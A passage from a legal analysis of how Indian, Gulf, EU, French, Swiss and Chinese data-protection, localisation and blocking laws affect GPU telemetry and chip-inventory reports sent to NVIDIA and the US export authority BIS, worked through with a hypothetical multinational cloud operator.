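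None of these provisions is in force yet. The next major phase of the Act starts on 13 May 2027, according to a ministry release in The Tribune's *Govt opens registration for consent managers under DPDP Act* (2026). Mondaq's *MeitY Plans To Cut Short DPDP Compliance Timeline* (2026) reports that in January the ministry proposed bringing rules 13(4) and 15 into force immediately. It had not issued an amendment to do so by early October, according to Maheshwari & Co.'s *DPDP Act & DPDP Rules, 2025 Compliance Checklist For Indian Companies* (2026). The government also had not published a list of restricted countries by September, when Dhumal complained in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet* that lawyers were already redrafting contracts as if rule 15 applied.

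Until May, rules from 2011 govern transfers. They cover only sensitive data, such as passwords and health records, not an administrator's work email address. From May, the operator will need a legal ground for sending the address. AZB & Partners' *Data Protection Leader* (2026) describes the Act as based mainly on consent, with a few "legitimate uses" that include employment matters. The Act has no stricter category for sensitive data, so the same rules apply to a student's utilization trace and her email address. Fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees (about $28 million) for poor security and 500 million rupees for most other violations, according to PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), an explainer from the government's press office.

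### The 180-day log rule

In April 2022, India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In (2022), directed all service providers, data centers, companies and government bodies to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". The rule applies to every GPU in Mumbai, whoever rents it. It covers machine logs whether or not they identify anyone, so removing names from a report does not avoid it.

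Whether copies of the logs may leave India depends on later guidance. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* says companies may also store logs abroad if they can produce them for the agency within a reasonable time. Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the new CERT-In Directions* concludes that companies need not keep logs only in India. Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* doubts that the agency meant to dilute the duty to store logs in India, noting that the next answer in the FAQs requires foreign service providers' logs to be stored there. The guidance states that it is not a legal document.

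The guidance leaves it unclear whether a company could keep its only copy abroad. The operator can avoid that question by keeping a full set of logs in Mumbai and sending a copy to California, which satisfies the directions on either reading. It should not rely on NVIDIA's portal as its archive. From May 2027, rule 8(3) of the DPDP Rules will also require companies to keep logs connected with the processing of personal data for at least a year, and to make sure their cloud providers do the same. The rule does not specify where the logs must be kept.

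The 2022 directions also require cloud providers to record who their customers are. BIS's remote access rule requires much the same information from sellers, so the Mumbai operator will already have these records.

### Payment data and a bank's contracts

India's best-known local-only rule comes from its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, which since 2018 has required banks and payment companies to store all payment data only in India. The Reserve Bank's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019) lets a company process a payment abroad but requires it to delete the data there within 24 hours or one business day, whichever is earlier. The company needs the Reserve Bank's approval to share the data with an overseas regulator. The rule also covers vendors that a bank hires for its payment services, which would include a cloud company that runs its fraud screening.

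Payment data means the details of a transaction: names, account numbers, passwords, amounts, times, and information on the systems at either end. None of the 45 metadata fields in full telemetry contains these details, and neither does a power reading. Payment data is more likely to leak through a support request. If an engineer in Mumbai sends NVIDIA a crash log from a fraud-screening server, the log could contain fragments of card payments, which could not legally be kept in California.

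The bank's contract restricts more than the payment rule does. The Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions* require a commercial bank's IT outsourcing contract to specify which types of data the provider may share with any other party, include a non-disclosure agreement, and provide for suitable matching arrangements between the provider and equipment manufacturers. NVIDIA made the chips, so the bank can reasonably expect it to accept the same limits as the operator. If the provider is based abroad, the bank must also monitor government policies in that country.

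The bank in effect decides, because its contract can permit Fleet Intelligence to collect temperatures and serial numbers but forbid sending BIS the bank's name. A bank's compliance department may still refuse, since it gains little from American chip audits and would have to explain them to the Reserve Bank's inspectors.

### Conditions for India's government clouds

Indian ministries rent computing from providers that MeitY has approved, or "empanelled". There were 30 of these providers as of September, including the Indian subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (The Hans India, *India’s cloud data capacity projected to grow nearly 4-5 times by 2030*, 2026).

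The 2017 contract guidelines from India's IT ministry, quoted in NDTV's *Government IT data on cloud must be stored within India says MeitY*, guarantee that "all services including data" will reside in India. That wording is broad enough to include logs and metadata, and arguably the service that monitors the machines. According to *MeitY empanelled cloud service offerings used for storage of government data*, a minister told parliament that providers sign a legal undertaking that the data will stay in India and that no outside legal framework will apply.

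An operator that runs an agent for American export audits would find that promise awkward to sign. But the American companies' subsidiaries have also won approval, although their parents have to obey American law, so the ministry probably takes the promise to be about customers' data and the service in India. An operator could argue that a list of serial numbers is neither customers' data nor part of that service.

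It would be risky to send the list without asking, though. DeitY's *Corrigendum 3*, an older set of terms from the ministry's predecessor, protects information derived from a government project "in any form". If a provider disclosed such information to outsiders without an order from an Indian court or authority, the government could end the contract, blacklist the provider and sue. A request from BIS is not such an order. An inventory that says which 128 GPUs serve the ministry looks like information derived from the project. An inventory of all 1,024 GPUs without customers' names is much easier to defend, because it would be the same if the ministry were not a customer.

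The Indian government may also use foreign clouds less. NDTV's *Government Datasets To Be Shifted To Indigenous Cloud Infra* reports a plan, discussed in October, to move official datasets from Amazon and Google to Indian infrastructure before the DPDP Act's main provisions take effect.

Some customers are hard to classify. The IndiaAI Mission, a state program, gives Indian start-ups and universities affordable time on more than 45,000 GPUs. The user may be a small start-up, but the state pays for part of the facility, so the operator has to check the Mission's contract as well as the start-up's.

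### Saudi Arabia

The 2021 text of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) allowed transfers of personal data abroad only in narrow cases, but the government revised it in 2023 before it took effect. Article 29 now permits transfers for several purposes, including performing an obligation under an agreement to which the Kingdom is a party and serving the Kingdom's interests. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) added other purposes in a separate transfer regulation, such as the central management of a company's operations.

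The exporter must send only the minimum personal data needed, the transfer must not harm Saudi Arabia's national security or vital interests, and the destination must protect the data adequately. If SDAIA, the Saudi data authority, has not recognized the destination, the exporter can use SDAIA's standard contract clauses, much as in Europe. To send the data of three administrators in Riyadh, the exporter would need a short contract and a notice. A Saudi official could use the vital-interests condition to object to an American audit, but only to the extent that the report contains personal data.

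Saudi government data falls under a different system, in which public bodies classify their data as top secret, secret, confidential (some translations say "restricted") or public, according to the harm a leak would do. The rules still apply when a ministry hands the data to a contractor. A ministry could classify the location and size of its computing, and the operator then could not report them to anyone without the ministry's consent.

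Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority issued its Cloud Cybersecurity Controls in 2020 for providers that serve government bodies and the owners of critical national infrastructure. The 2020 edition required these providers to run the service, including their monitoring and support systems, from inside the country. Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring system with a portal in the United States, so under that wording the operator could not run it on the ministry's servers. The authority has since relaxed some of its location requirements, so the operator has to check which edition its contract incorporates.

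Under the Saudi Central Bank's 2017 cybersecurity framework, banks should in principle use only cloud services located in the Kingdom, and need the central bank's explicit approval to use others. The framework also bars cloud providers from using a bank's data for secondary purposes. The GPUs in Riyadh meet the location requirement. It is less clear whether an agent that reports on them to California does, because part of the supervision happens outside the Kingdom.

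### The two reports for three customers

The table applies these rules to full telemetry and the inventory report. It assumes that the operator has replaced named contacts with a shared mailbox and that the inventory does not name customers.

| Site and customer | Full telemetry | Inventory report |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, start-up | lawful, if 180 days of logs stay in India | lawful |
| Mumbai, bank | only as the bank's contract permits; no payment data in support files | probably lawful; the contract may require notice |
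| Mumbai, ministry | very likely a breach of the cloud conditions | defensible for the whole site; risky if it singles out the ministry's GPUs |
| Riyadh, start-up | lawful | lawful |
| Riyadh, bank | needs the bank's consent and perhaps the central bank's | probably lawful |
| Riyadh, ministry | barred under the 2020 cloud controls | depends on how the ministry classifies the facts |

Neither country stops the start-up from sending its attestation reports abroad, and this result hardly depends on the start-up itself. Its GPUs produce ordinary machine data, which the operator may export as long as it keeps its Indian logs.

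The obvious remedy for the ministries is to keep the agent off their 16 servers. The operator would then stream telemetry from 896 GPUs at each site and list the other 128 only in the inventory. That satisfies the ministry but may not satisfy NVIDIA, which has not said whether neoclouds can exempt some of their servers. An operator that cannot get an exemption may have to choose between its government customers and its supply of GPUs. Many neoclouds would readily choose the GPUs, and the ministry would end up with a local provider that has older chips.

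Including customers' names makes all six inventories harder to send. The entry "Number 1234567890213, verified, Riyadh" describes the operator's property, but adding a bank's name to it would also disclose a business relationship that the bank may have a contractual right to keep private.

### The UAE and Qatar

The United Arab Emirates has several data protection laws, and the one that applies depends on where the company is registered and what it does. The federal law, Decree-Law 45 of 2021, allows transfers to countries with adequate protection, and to other countries under contracts or with consent. It took effect in January 2022, but the deadline for companies to comply depends on executive regulations that the government was still preparing in 2025.

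The federal law also exempts government data, the security services, and health and banking data that have their own legislation. The health legislation requires data to be kept in the country, with limited exceptions. The federal law would therefore not stop a ministry in Abu Dhabi from sending a chip report abroad, and the ministry would look to security policy and the contract instead.

Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own data protection regulators and their own laws, modeled on European ones. Both allow transfers on the basis of adequacy decisions or standard clauses. The DIFC has recognized the privacy law of California, where NVIDIA has its headquarters, as adequate, so a cloud company registered in the DIFC could send NVIDIA its administrators' names with less paperwork than the same company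 elsewhere in Dubai. The DIFC's law also requires a company to check that a public authority's request for personal data is valid and proportionate before answering it, so a direct request from BIS would take longer to answer.

Under Qatar's 2016 privacy law, companies may not restrict flows of personal data across borders unless the processing breaks the law or could seriously harm the person concerned. The Qatar Financial Centre has its own data protection rules, as do the free zones in the Emirates.

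### Data embassies

Gulf governments want foreign customers for their data centers, but those customers worry about Gulf law. One answer is the data embassy, a data center in one country that holds data under another country's law. Estonia set up the best-known example in Luxembourg, where it keeps backups of state records on servers with protections similar to an embassy's.

Bahrain extended the idea to commercial clouds with Legislative Decree 56 of 2018, which makes data that a foreign customer stores in a Bahraini data center subject to the law of the customer's own country. For example, a French court can order a cloud company in Manama to hand over a French customer's files, and Bahrain's authorities help enforce the order.

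Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 with three models:

- In a private hub, a foreign government uses the data center exclusively for its own purposes, under a treaty that gives the site privileges and immunities.
- In an extended hub, a company runs the data center and serves customers under the foreign country's law, again on the basis of an agreement between the two governments.
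- In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider hosts customers whose content is subject to the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts help carry out that state's orders.

A hub under American law would not settle which law governs chip reports, because Bahrain's decree and the virtual hub change the law only for customers' content. GPU serial numbers and other inventory data belong to the operator, so they would stay under Saudi or Bahraini law, which hardly restricts them. It is less clear which law would govern utilization data, since it records how the customer's work used the operator's machine.

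A private hub could make verification harder. If France took over 128 servers in Riyadh as a private hub, a BIS officer who wanted to count the GPUs would need French permission and Saudi cooperation, and the operator could not install a software agent on machines that the French state controls. The American exporter could deal with this by writing the inspections into the export license, but only before the site gains its immunities.

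### Reporting terms in the US chip agreements

The two largest Gulf states have agreed to American conditions in exchange for chips. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a partnership that includes an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Commerce Department said that the UAE had committed to further align its national security regulations with American ones, including strong protections against diversion, and that American companies would operate the data centers.

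The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic AI Partnership in November 2025. The Commerce Department then authorized exports to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips if it met rigorous security and reporting requirements. The department did not say what the reports contain, how often the companies send them, or whether the chips sign them.

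Even without the details, the conditions weaken the claim that Gulf data law blocks chip reporting. Both governments knew when they welcomed these deals that their national champions would report to Washington, and neither publicly objected that its own law forbade such reporting. TechNet's prediction that governments will respond to verification with new localization mandates looks weakest in the Gulf, at least while chip shipments continue.

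The Saudi agreement may also provide a basis for transferring personal data, since Article 29 of the PDPL allows transfers that such an agreement requires. If the partnership requires Humain to report to BIS, Humain could rely on that obligation to send the name of the manager who signs its reports. But the partnership was announced in general terms and may impose no obligation on other companies, such as the hypothetical operator in Riyadh. That operator would then have to argue that its report serves the Kingdom's interests, or leave the name out.

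## Laws against handing information to foreign authorities

The operator in Riyadh can avoid the Saudi transfer rules by leaving a manager's name out of its report to BIS, the US export control office. Leaving out fields does much less against blocking statutes and similar laws, because these depend on who receives the information and why. A technician in Shanghai can generally give NVIDIA's repair desk the serial number of a faulty GPU, but giving the same number to a BIS agent without a Chinese authority's approval breaks Chinese law. Since the number describes a machine in both cases, the distinction between personal and machine data, which decided most questions in Frankfurt, matters much less here.

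Governments wrote most of these laws to stop foreign officials from gathering evidence in the country without asking. The official way to ask is through a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), under which one country's authorities request evidence from another's. A company that answers a foreign official directly bypasses its own government.

France and Switzerland have two of the best-known laws of this kind. The operator has no site in either country, so suppose it opens one in Marseille and one in Zurich, each with 1,024 GPUs.

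### Foreign demands under the GDPR and the Data Act

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a judgment or administrative decision from outside the EU that requires a company to hand over personal data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, between the requesting country and the EU or a member state. This rule is "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer", so a company may still choose to comply with a demand that has no legal force in the EU if it finds another legal basis for the transfer.

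The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) apply the article to any official request from a foreign public body, even if it isn't titled a "decision" and the company faces no penalty for refusing. Neither the request nor Article 48 itself permits the transfer, so the company needs a lawful ground for processing the data and one of the ordinary transfer routes.

If BIS emailed the Frankfurt operator to ask which employee signed for a delivery of eight GPUs, the operator could claim a legitimate interest in staying on good terms with BIS, but the EDPB accepts that ground only in exceptional circumstances. The EDPB also considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority is using its official powers. To transfer the data, the operator would also have to rely on the narrow exceptions in Article 49, which suit a single answer in a dispute better than routine quarterly disclosures.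 If BIS is investigating a crime, the EDPB advises referring BIS to the German authorities under the MLAT. No office issues permits under Article 48, though a company in doubt may consult its justice ministry. Breaching Article 48 carries the same fines as other unlawful transfers.

Article 48 has no effect on the line "1234567890213, verified, Frankfurt", which contains no personal data. Article 32 of the Data Act covers that kind of information, but it binds only providers of data processing services, which broadly means cloud companies, including operators that rent out GPUs on demand. The article, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, requires providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures, including contracts" to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held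 in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law.

The article applies only where there is a conflict, which excludes most chip data. According to the preamble, conflicts can arise over national security, trade secrets and contractual promises of confidentiality. Disclosing an operator's list of its own GPUs usually creates no such conflict. If a carmaker trains a driving model on 16 rented servers, however, disclosing the utilization record might create one, because the record could show competitors when the project started and how large it is.

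If a foreign authority demands such protected data and no international agreement applies, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the authority to give reasons and keep the demand specific, for example by linking it to a suspect or a violation. A foreign court must also be able to review the provider's objection and take into account the interests that EU law protects. The provider can ask the competent national authority for an opinion, and may refuse the demand if the opinion is negative or does not arrive within a month. If it complies, it must hand over as little as possible and normally tell the customer first. A demand for quarterly utilization data from every data center in Germany would probably fail because it would name neither a suspect nor a violation. Each member state sets its own penalties.

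### Why the EU Blocking Statute does not cover chip controls

Most people who ask whether Europeans may obey American export rules have in mind the EU's Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96. The EU adopted it in 1996 in response to American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. Article 5 forbids EU residents and companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex, or with actions based on them. A company that would suffer serious damage by not complying can ask the European Commission for permission to comply. Member states set the penalties for violations.

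The annex lists only American measures on Cuba and Iran. It does not include the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 or the regulations that BIS issues under it, on which chip controls rest, so the Frankfurt operator can follow the chip controls without breaching the statute. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the first interpretation of the statute according to HCCH (the Hague conference on private international law), the CJEU held that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. That is a broad reading of the duty, but the duty still covers only the measures listed in the annex.

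The statute's annex lists two American defense authorization acts, those for 1993 and 2012, because Congress used them to pass sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Since the annex names particular acts, chip tracking will not fall under the statute even if this year's defense act contains the Chip Security Act. The Commission could add the chip rules by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council could veto. Adding them would be an openly hostile step toward Washington.

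Germany has a narrower rule. Section 7 of its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance forbids residents to make declarations in foreign trade by which they join a boycott of another country, with fines of up to €500,000. A chip inventory contains no such declaration. A certificate that the operator will never rent to Chinese companies comes closer to being one, though lawyers could argue about whether a control on one technology is a boycott.

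### France's duty to ask first

France's Law 68-678 began in 1968 as a shipping law, and parliament extended it to the whole economy in 1980. It contains two different prohibitions.

Article 1 of the French blocking statute applies to French citizens, residents of France, and the managers and employees of any company with its seat or an establishment there. It forbids them to give foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order (quoted in Afep-Medef's *Guide identification données sensibles*, 2022, a handbook from two French business associations). The ban covers any form of communication in any place, so it also applies to a French citizen who works for the operator in Frankfurt.

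Article 1 bis forbids anyone to request, seek or communicate such information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, even if disclosing it would do no such harm. Treaties take precedence over both articles. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Regain d'intérêt pour la loi dite de blocage*, a breach carries up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, which courts can multiply (by five for a company).

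If BIS opens a case about GPUs missing from Marseille, a list of serial numbers is evidence, and Article 1 bis covers it even if it is harmless. A routine inventory isn't part of a case, so the operator mainly has to consider Article 1. Reporting a thousand rented GPUs would hardly affect France's essential interests unless the tenants include, say, the defense ministry. Checks on whether a buyer is complying with an export license are harder to classify because the law doesn't define administrative proceedings.

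Since 2022 the operator hasn't had to classify them alone. Jones Day's *France Adopts a New Decree* (2022) explains that companies must now take foreign requests to the SISSE, the economic security department in the finance ministry. A government leaflet, the Direction générale des entreprises' *Comment réagir à une demande étrangère d'informations ?*, shows how wide the duty is. It tells companies to contact the SISSE without delay, and before any communication, in cases such as these:

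- a foreign authority plans to audit the company's site in France;
- the company wants to volunteer extra documents in a foreign proceeding;
- the company wants to report itself to a foreign authority that has not opened a case;
- a company with activities that matter to French sovereignty has to supply sensitive information for a foreign certificate, tender or grant.

The leaflet expressly includes French subsidiaries of foreign companies. The SISSE checks whether an official channel exists between the two states and how sensitive the documents are. It can redirect the request to that channel or decide that certain documents may not leave France. The company receives an opinion, normally within a month, with an English translation that it can forward to the foreign authority. A BIS officer's visit to the Marseille site therefore requires a letter to the SISSE beforehand, even if the officer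 only wants to count machines.

### Swiss rules on official acts and trade secrets

Article 271 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), as given on droit-bilingue.ch, makes it a crime to carry out acts for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission if those acts are a matter for public authorities. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty, and at least one year in prison in serious cases. Anyone who facilitates such an act is equally liable. Switzerland has no dedicated office for approving the release of documents, but the federal government can permit such acts, usually through the department responsible for the subject.

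Switzerland's parliament enacted the ban in 1935 against foreign spies, and it protects the state's monopoly on official power, according to Mondaq's *New precedent does not provide clear guidance*. The ban covers acts that are official by nature, whoever performs them. A BIS officer who opens racks in Zurich to check serial numbers clearly needs permission. An NVIDIA employee who does the same on BIS's behalf probably needs it too, and NVIDIA plans to visit its customers' sites. Checking the racks to replace a faulty GPU would not count as an official act.

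In November 2021 the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had client files taken to the United States and handed to the Justice Department in an attempt to settle a tax case. A company may generally give a foreign authority its own information, but not unpublished information that identifies clients, which the authority would otherwise have had to request through official assistance. By that reasoning, the Zurich operator could send BIS a list of its own GPUs, but not the names of the tenants who rent them.

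Article 273 punishes anyone who makes a Swiss manufacturing or trade secret available to a foreign authority, organization or private company, with the same maximum of three years in ordinary cases. Here the owner's consent usually takes the place of official approval. The operator can reveal how many GPUs it owns, but it needs a tenant's consent before sending anyone abroad measurements that reveal the tenant's secrets. If the operator sends a pharmaceutical company's utilization trace to NVIDIA without asking, Article 273 could apply even if BIS never sees it.

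### China's approval rule and its orders not to comply

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the PIPL sets the same rule for personal information. Both articles apply regardless of how important the data is. A list of 1,024 GPUs that counts as general data could go to NVIDIA without an assessment but still needs approval to go to BIS. The operator could argue that BIS is a licensing office rather than a law enforcement body, but that argument is weak because BIS also employs agents who investigate and arrest smugglers.

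A company that breaks Article 36 faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the company can lose its license. Responsible managers face fines of up to 500,000 yuan. For grave breaches of the PIPL, fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

The main difficulty is getting approval. China's Ministry of Justice handles requests for assistance in court cases, but neither law specifies a deadline or which office would decide on a foreign regulator's audit. The operator would have to ask the ministry, and perhaps the CAC, for approval and explain why it wants to help enforce restrictions that Beijing opposes.

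China has also built up rules that resemble the EU Blocking Statute. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes the Commerce Ministry's 2021 blocking rules, which address foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese parties from trading normally with third countries. Chinese companies must tell the ministry within 30 days if such a measure affects them. The ministry can then forbid compliance, grant exemptions on request, and fine companies that disobey. An American demand for an inventory from Shanghai fits these rules poorly because no third country is involved. The American rule on remote access fits much better, since it can prevent a Chinese company from renting GPUs in Malaysia.

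On 13 April 2026 the State Council added a stronger instrument, Decree 835. Under Article 6, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"*, the justice authorities can determine that a foreign measure is improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. They consider whether it violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether it harms China, its citizens or its companies. Once they announce such a determination, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so unless the authorities approve an exception of specified scope.

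Under the decree, officials can inspect a company's premises, copy its documents, and order it not to comply with a foreign measure. Anyone who violates such an order risks fines, limits on trade and cross-border data flows, and restrictions on leaving or entering China. People who suffer losses because a company assisted a foreign measure can sue the company in Chinese courts. Foreign companies that promote a measure can be put on a list, and listed companies may lose their assets in China and access to data from China. Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* notes that the decree has no detailed implementing guidelines and leaves key terms undefined.

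The Justice Ministry is known to have used the decree to declare a foreign measure improper twice, both times over requests for information. In May it ruled against the EU's investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, and in August against the EU's inquiry into a takeover bid by the online retailer JD.com. A ministry spokesperson complained that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information located in China", according to *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. An American demand for chip inventories from Shanghai would fit that description, whatever its purpose.

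The decree would not bar anyone from answering until the ministry announced a determination on chip controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American remote access rule "long-arm jurisdiction". His remark has no legal effect by itself, but it uses the decree's vocabulary. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* reports that the Commerce Ministry has separately issued a first blocking order against US sanctions, so the government is willing to use these powers against Washington.

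A companion regulation, Decree 834, covers supply chains. According to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction*, Article 13 places audits, questionnaires and site visits that collect supply chain information in China under closer scrutiny but does not create a new ban. A chip audit in Shanghai collects such information, so breaching the data laws during the audit would also breach this regulation.

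### From the operator to NVIDIA to BIS

In the cases so far, the operator deals with BIS directly. NVIDIA's plan for neoclouds suggests a different route:

1. The operator sends data to NVIDIA under a contract.
2. NVIDIA stores the data in the United States.
3. BIS audits NVIDIA and reads the data there.

In the United States, export rules require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years and produce them when BIS asks. Under the remote access rule, BIS also expects exporters to keep files on how foreign data centers check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An audit of NVIDIA could therefore show BIS how the Frankfurt site checks its customers, as well as which chips it has.

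The table shows where each law applies if the operator and NVIDIA follow this route.

| Law | Operator sends the data to NVIDIA | NVIDIA stores it in the US | BIS audits NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 48 | no; ordinary transfer rules apply | no | no |
| Data Act, Article 32 | yes, if the data is protected, for example as a tenant's trade secret | no; the copy is outside the EU | no |
| France, Article 1 | no; NVIDIA is not a public authority | no | only for people whom the law binds, such as French citizens |
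| France, Article 1 bis | arguable, if the data is meant as evidence | no | arguable, but hard to enforce in California |
| Switzerland, Article 271 | arguable, if NVIDIA collects the data for BIS | no | no; the audit is not on Swiss soil |
| Switzerland, Article 273 | yes, for other people's trade secrets | no further act | possible |
| China, Articles 36 and 41 | not on their wording | no | not on their wording |
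| China, Decree 835 | yes, after an official determination | same | NVIDIA risks countermeasures |

The EDPB's guidelines on Article 48 of the GDPR consider an authority that asks a parent company in its own country for data held by an EU subsidiary. Article 48 does not apply to the subsidiary's transfer to the parent, because the request went to a company in the authority's own country. The same reasoning holds when an operator sends data to NVIDIA, although NVIDIA is its supplier and not its parent. The ordinary duties for transfers still apply. If the operator and NVIDIA use the standard contractual clauses, NVIDIA must normally tell the operator about a binding government request and challenge the request if it has good reason to think it unlawful.

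Article 32 of the Data Act protects non-personal data held in the EU, so it stops covering a copy once the copy is in California. If NVIDIA moved the portal to Ireland to reassure its European customers, the article would cover the data stored there, and NVIDIA, as the provider of an online service, might itself have to resist demands from BIS. The operator has its own duty before the data leaves. It has to consider whether a contract with NVIDIA that allows government audits adequately protects its tenants' secrets.

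The *Swiss Criminal Code* has a special provision for offences against the state committed abroad, and it covers Article 273, the rule on trade secrets. An NVIDIA employee in California who gave BIS a Zurich tenant's trade secret could in theory commit an offence under Swiss law, though a Swiss prosecutor would have little prospect of a trial.

### Whether the vendor route avoids these laws

The argument for sending attestations to the vendor rests on the wording of the laws. Article 36 of the Chinese law prohibits giving data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies, and NVIDIA is neither. Article 1 of the French law refers to foreign public authorities. The French and Swiss provisions are criminal laws, which courts are supposed to read narrowly, so a judge shouldn't extend them to a recipient that the legislature left out. A broader reading would also have absurd results. Every American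 supplier has to answer lawful demands from its government, so every email to an American software company would count as a disclosure to the US government. Lawmakers can cover private recipients explicitly when they want to, as the Swiss did in Article 273.

NVIDIA also has its own reasons for collecting the data. It built Fleet Intelligence to find failing hardware, and operators signed up for it before anyone made it compulsory. Temperature readings help engineers replace GPUs whether or not BIS ever asks for the data.

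However, the operator knows where the data is going. NVIDIA announced that neoclouds must use the tool so that the Commerce Department can audit them. An operator that enrolls after that announcement is sending its inventory to BIS through an intermediary, and the laws would protect very little if that were enough to avoid them. Several are written broadly enough to cover such indirect transfers. Article 1 bis of the French law does not say who has to receive the evidence. The Swiss law punishes anyone who facilitates an official act, and Decree 835 anyone who assists a foreign measure. Based on a 2023 CJEU judgment against Meta, the EDPB adds that a company can't rely on its legitimate interests to stockpile personal data in case the police ask for it, if that has nothing to do with its own business.

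The contract may decide the matter against the operator, because the clause permitting government audits, which NVIDIA probably needs under the Data Act, is written proof that both companies knew the purpose. The operator's lawyers in Frankfurt will want the clause included, but those in Shanghai will want it left out.

In Germany, the argument for the vendor route is clearly better, since the EDPB has accepted its main step and the remaining risk concerns the tenants' secrets. In France and Switzerland, it is good for maintenance data but weaker for data that NVIDIA collects only for BIS. In China, it could easily fail, because there is no published guidance on whether Article 36 covers indirect disclosure, regulators have wide discretion, and a determination under Decree 835 would defeat it immediately. An operator there could also face the espionage and state secrets laws, which can apply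 even when the recipient is not a law enforcement agency.

A useful test is whether the operator would send the data if BIS did not exist. It would often send full telemetry anyway, because it wants its GPUs repaired. The inventory report is less likely to pass, since the main reason to sign and submit a list of serial numbers is to satisfy an auditor. Privacy law gave the opposite result, because the inventory was easier to send and full telemetry needed careful editing.

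The route also depends on NVIDIA answering the auditor, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether it would. If each customer forwards its own inventory to BIS, the argument from the wording of the laws fails. It would also fail for location checks if BIS ran the landmark servers, because each signed reply from a GPU in Shanghai would go straight to a law enforcement body.

### Voluntary reports, license conditions, formal demands and treaty bodies

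Reporting voluntarily helps the operator under Article 48 of the GDPR, since an unsolicited report answers no request and only the ordinary transfer rules apply. Elsewhere it makes little difference. The French leaflet refers those who volunteer information to the SISSE, the Chinese ban on providing data doesn't depend on a foreign request, and the Swiss asset manager's firm was seeking a settlement when it handed over its files. India's clause on foreign states, once in force, could also cover a voluntary report if it contains personal data.

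Few reports to BIS are entirely voluntary. Under the remote access rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will provide Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a threshold of roughly 760 H200s. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data center's refusal to give enough information about its customers is a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. The Frankfurt operator has no legal duty to fill in the questionnaire, but it may not receive its next shipment if it refuses.

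In January 2026, BIS began to consider licenses for exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, if applicants meet certain conditions (BIS 2026). If the license for the Shanghai GPUs required regular reports from the buyer, the operator knowingly accepted that duty in exchange for the chips. That agreement is no defense in China, because Article 36 has no exception for reports that an operator has agreed to provide. The operator would need Chinese approval to send the reports and keep its license, and American consent to stop sending them. It should ask for both before the GPUs arrive, or seek a license that instead requires inspections that the two governments arrange.

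The same condition is easier to meet in Frankfurt. The EDPB interprets "official request" broadly, probably including a condition that BIS imposes on the operator, so Article 48 of the GDPR would apply to any names in the reports but not to a list of serial numbers. If the condition binds only NVIDIA, which passes it on by contract, the analysis of the vendor route applies instead.

These laws were made for formal demands, which leave the operator the least room. If BIS served a subpoena, an enforceable order to produce records, on the Marseille site, the operator would have to submit it to the SISSE, and Article 1 bis would probably cover everything BIS wanted as evidence. In Shanghai the operator would need approval under Article 36 even to disclose how many GPUs it has. Whether a total that the operator calculates abroad still counts as data stored in China is a separate question. The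 Zurich site would need permission to gather evidence on BIS's orders. A formal demand does have the advantage of starting the official procedures. BIS can take its case to the host government through an MLAT if it suspects a crime, and the company can refuse without appearing to hide something.

These laws would be less of an obstacle if the recipient were an international inspectorate set up by treaty to verify AI chips. Article 36 would not apply on its wording, since an inspectorate is not a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. The French law is subject to treaties, and Switzerland could use the treaty to authorize the inspectors' work on its territory. Under the Data Act, a demand for data from another country's authorities becomes enforceable in the EU if it is based on an international agreement with the EU or the member state, and an agreement could make the inspectorate's demands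 enforceable too.

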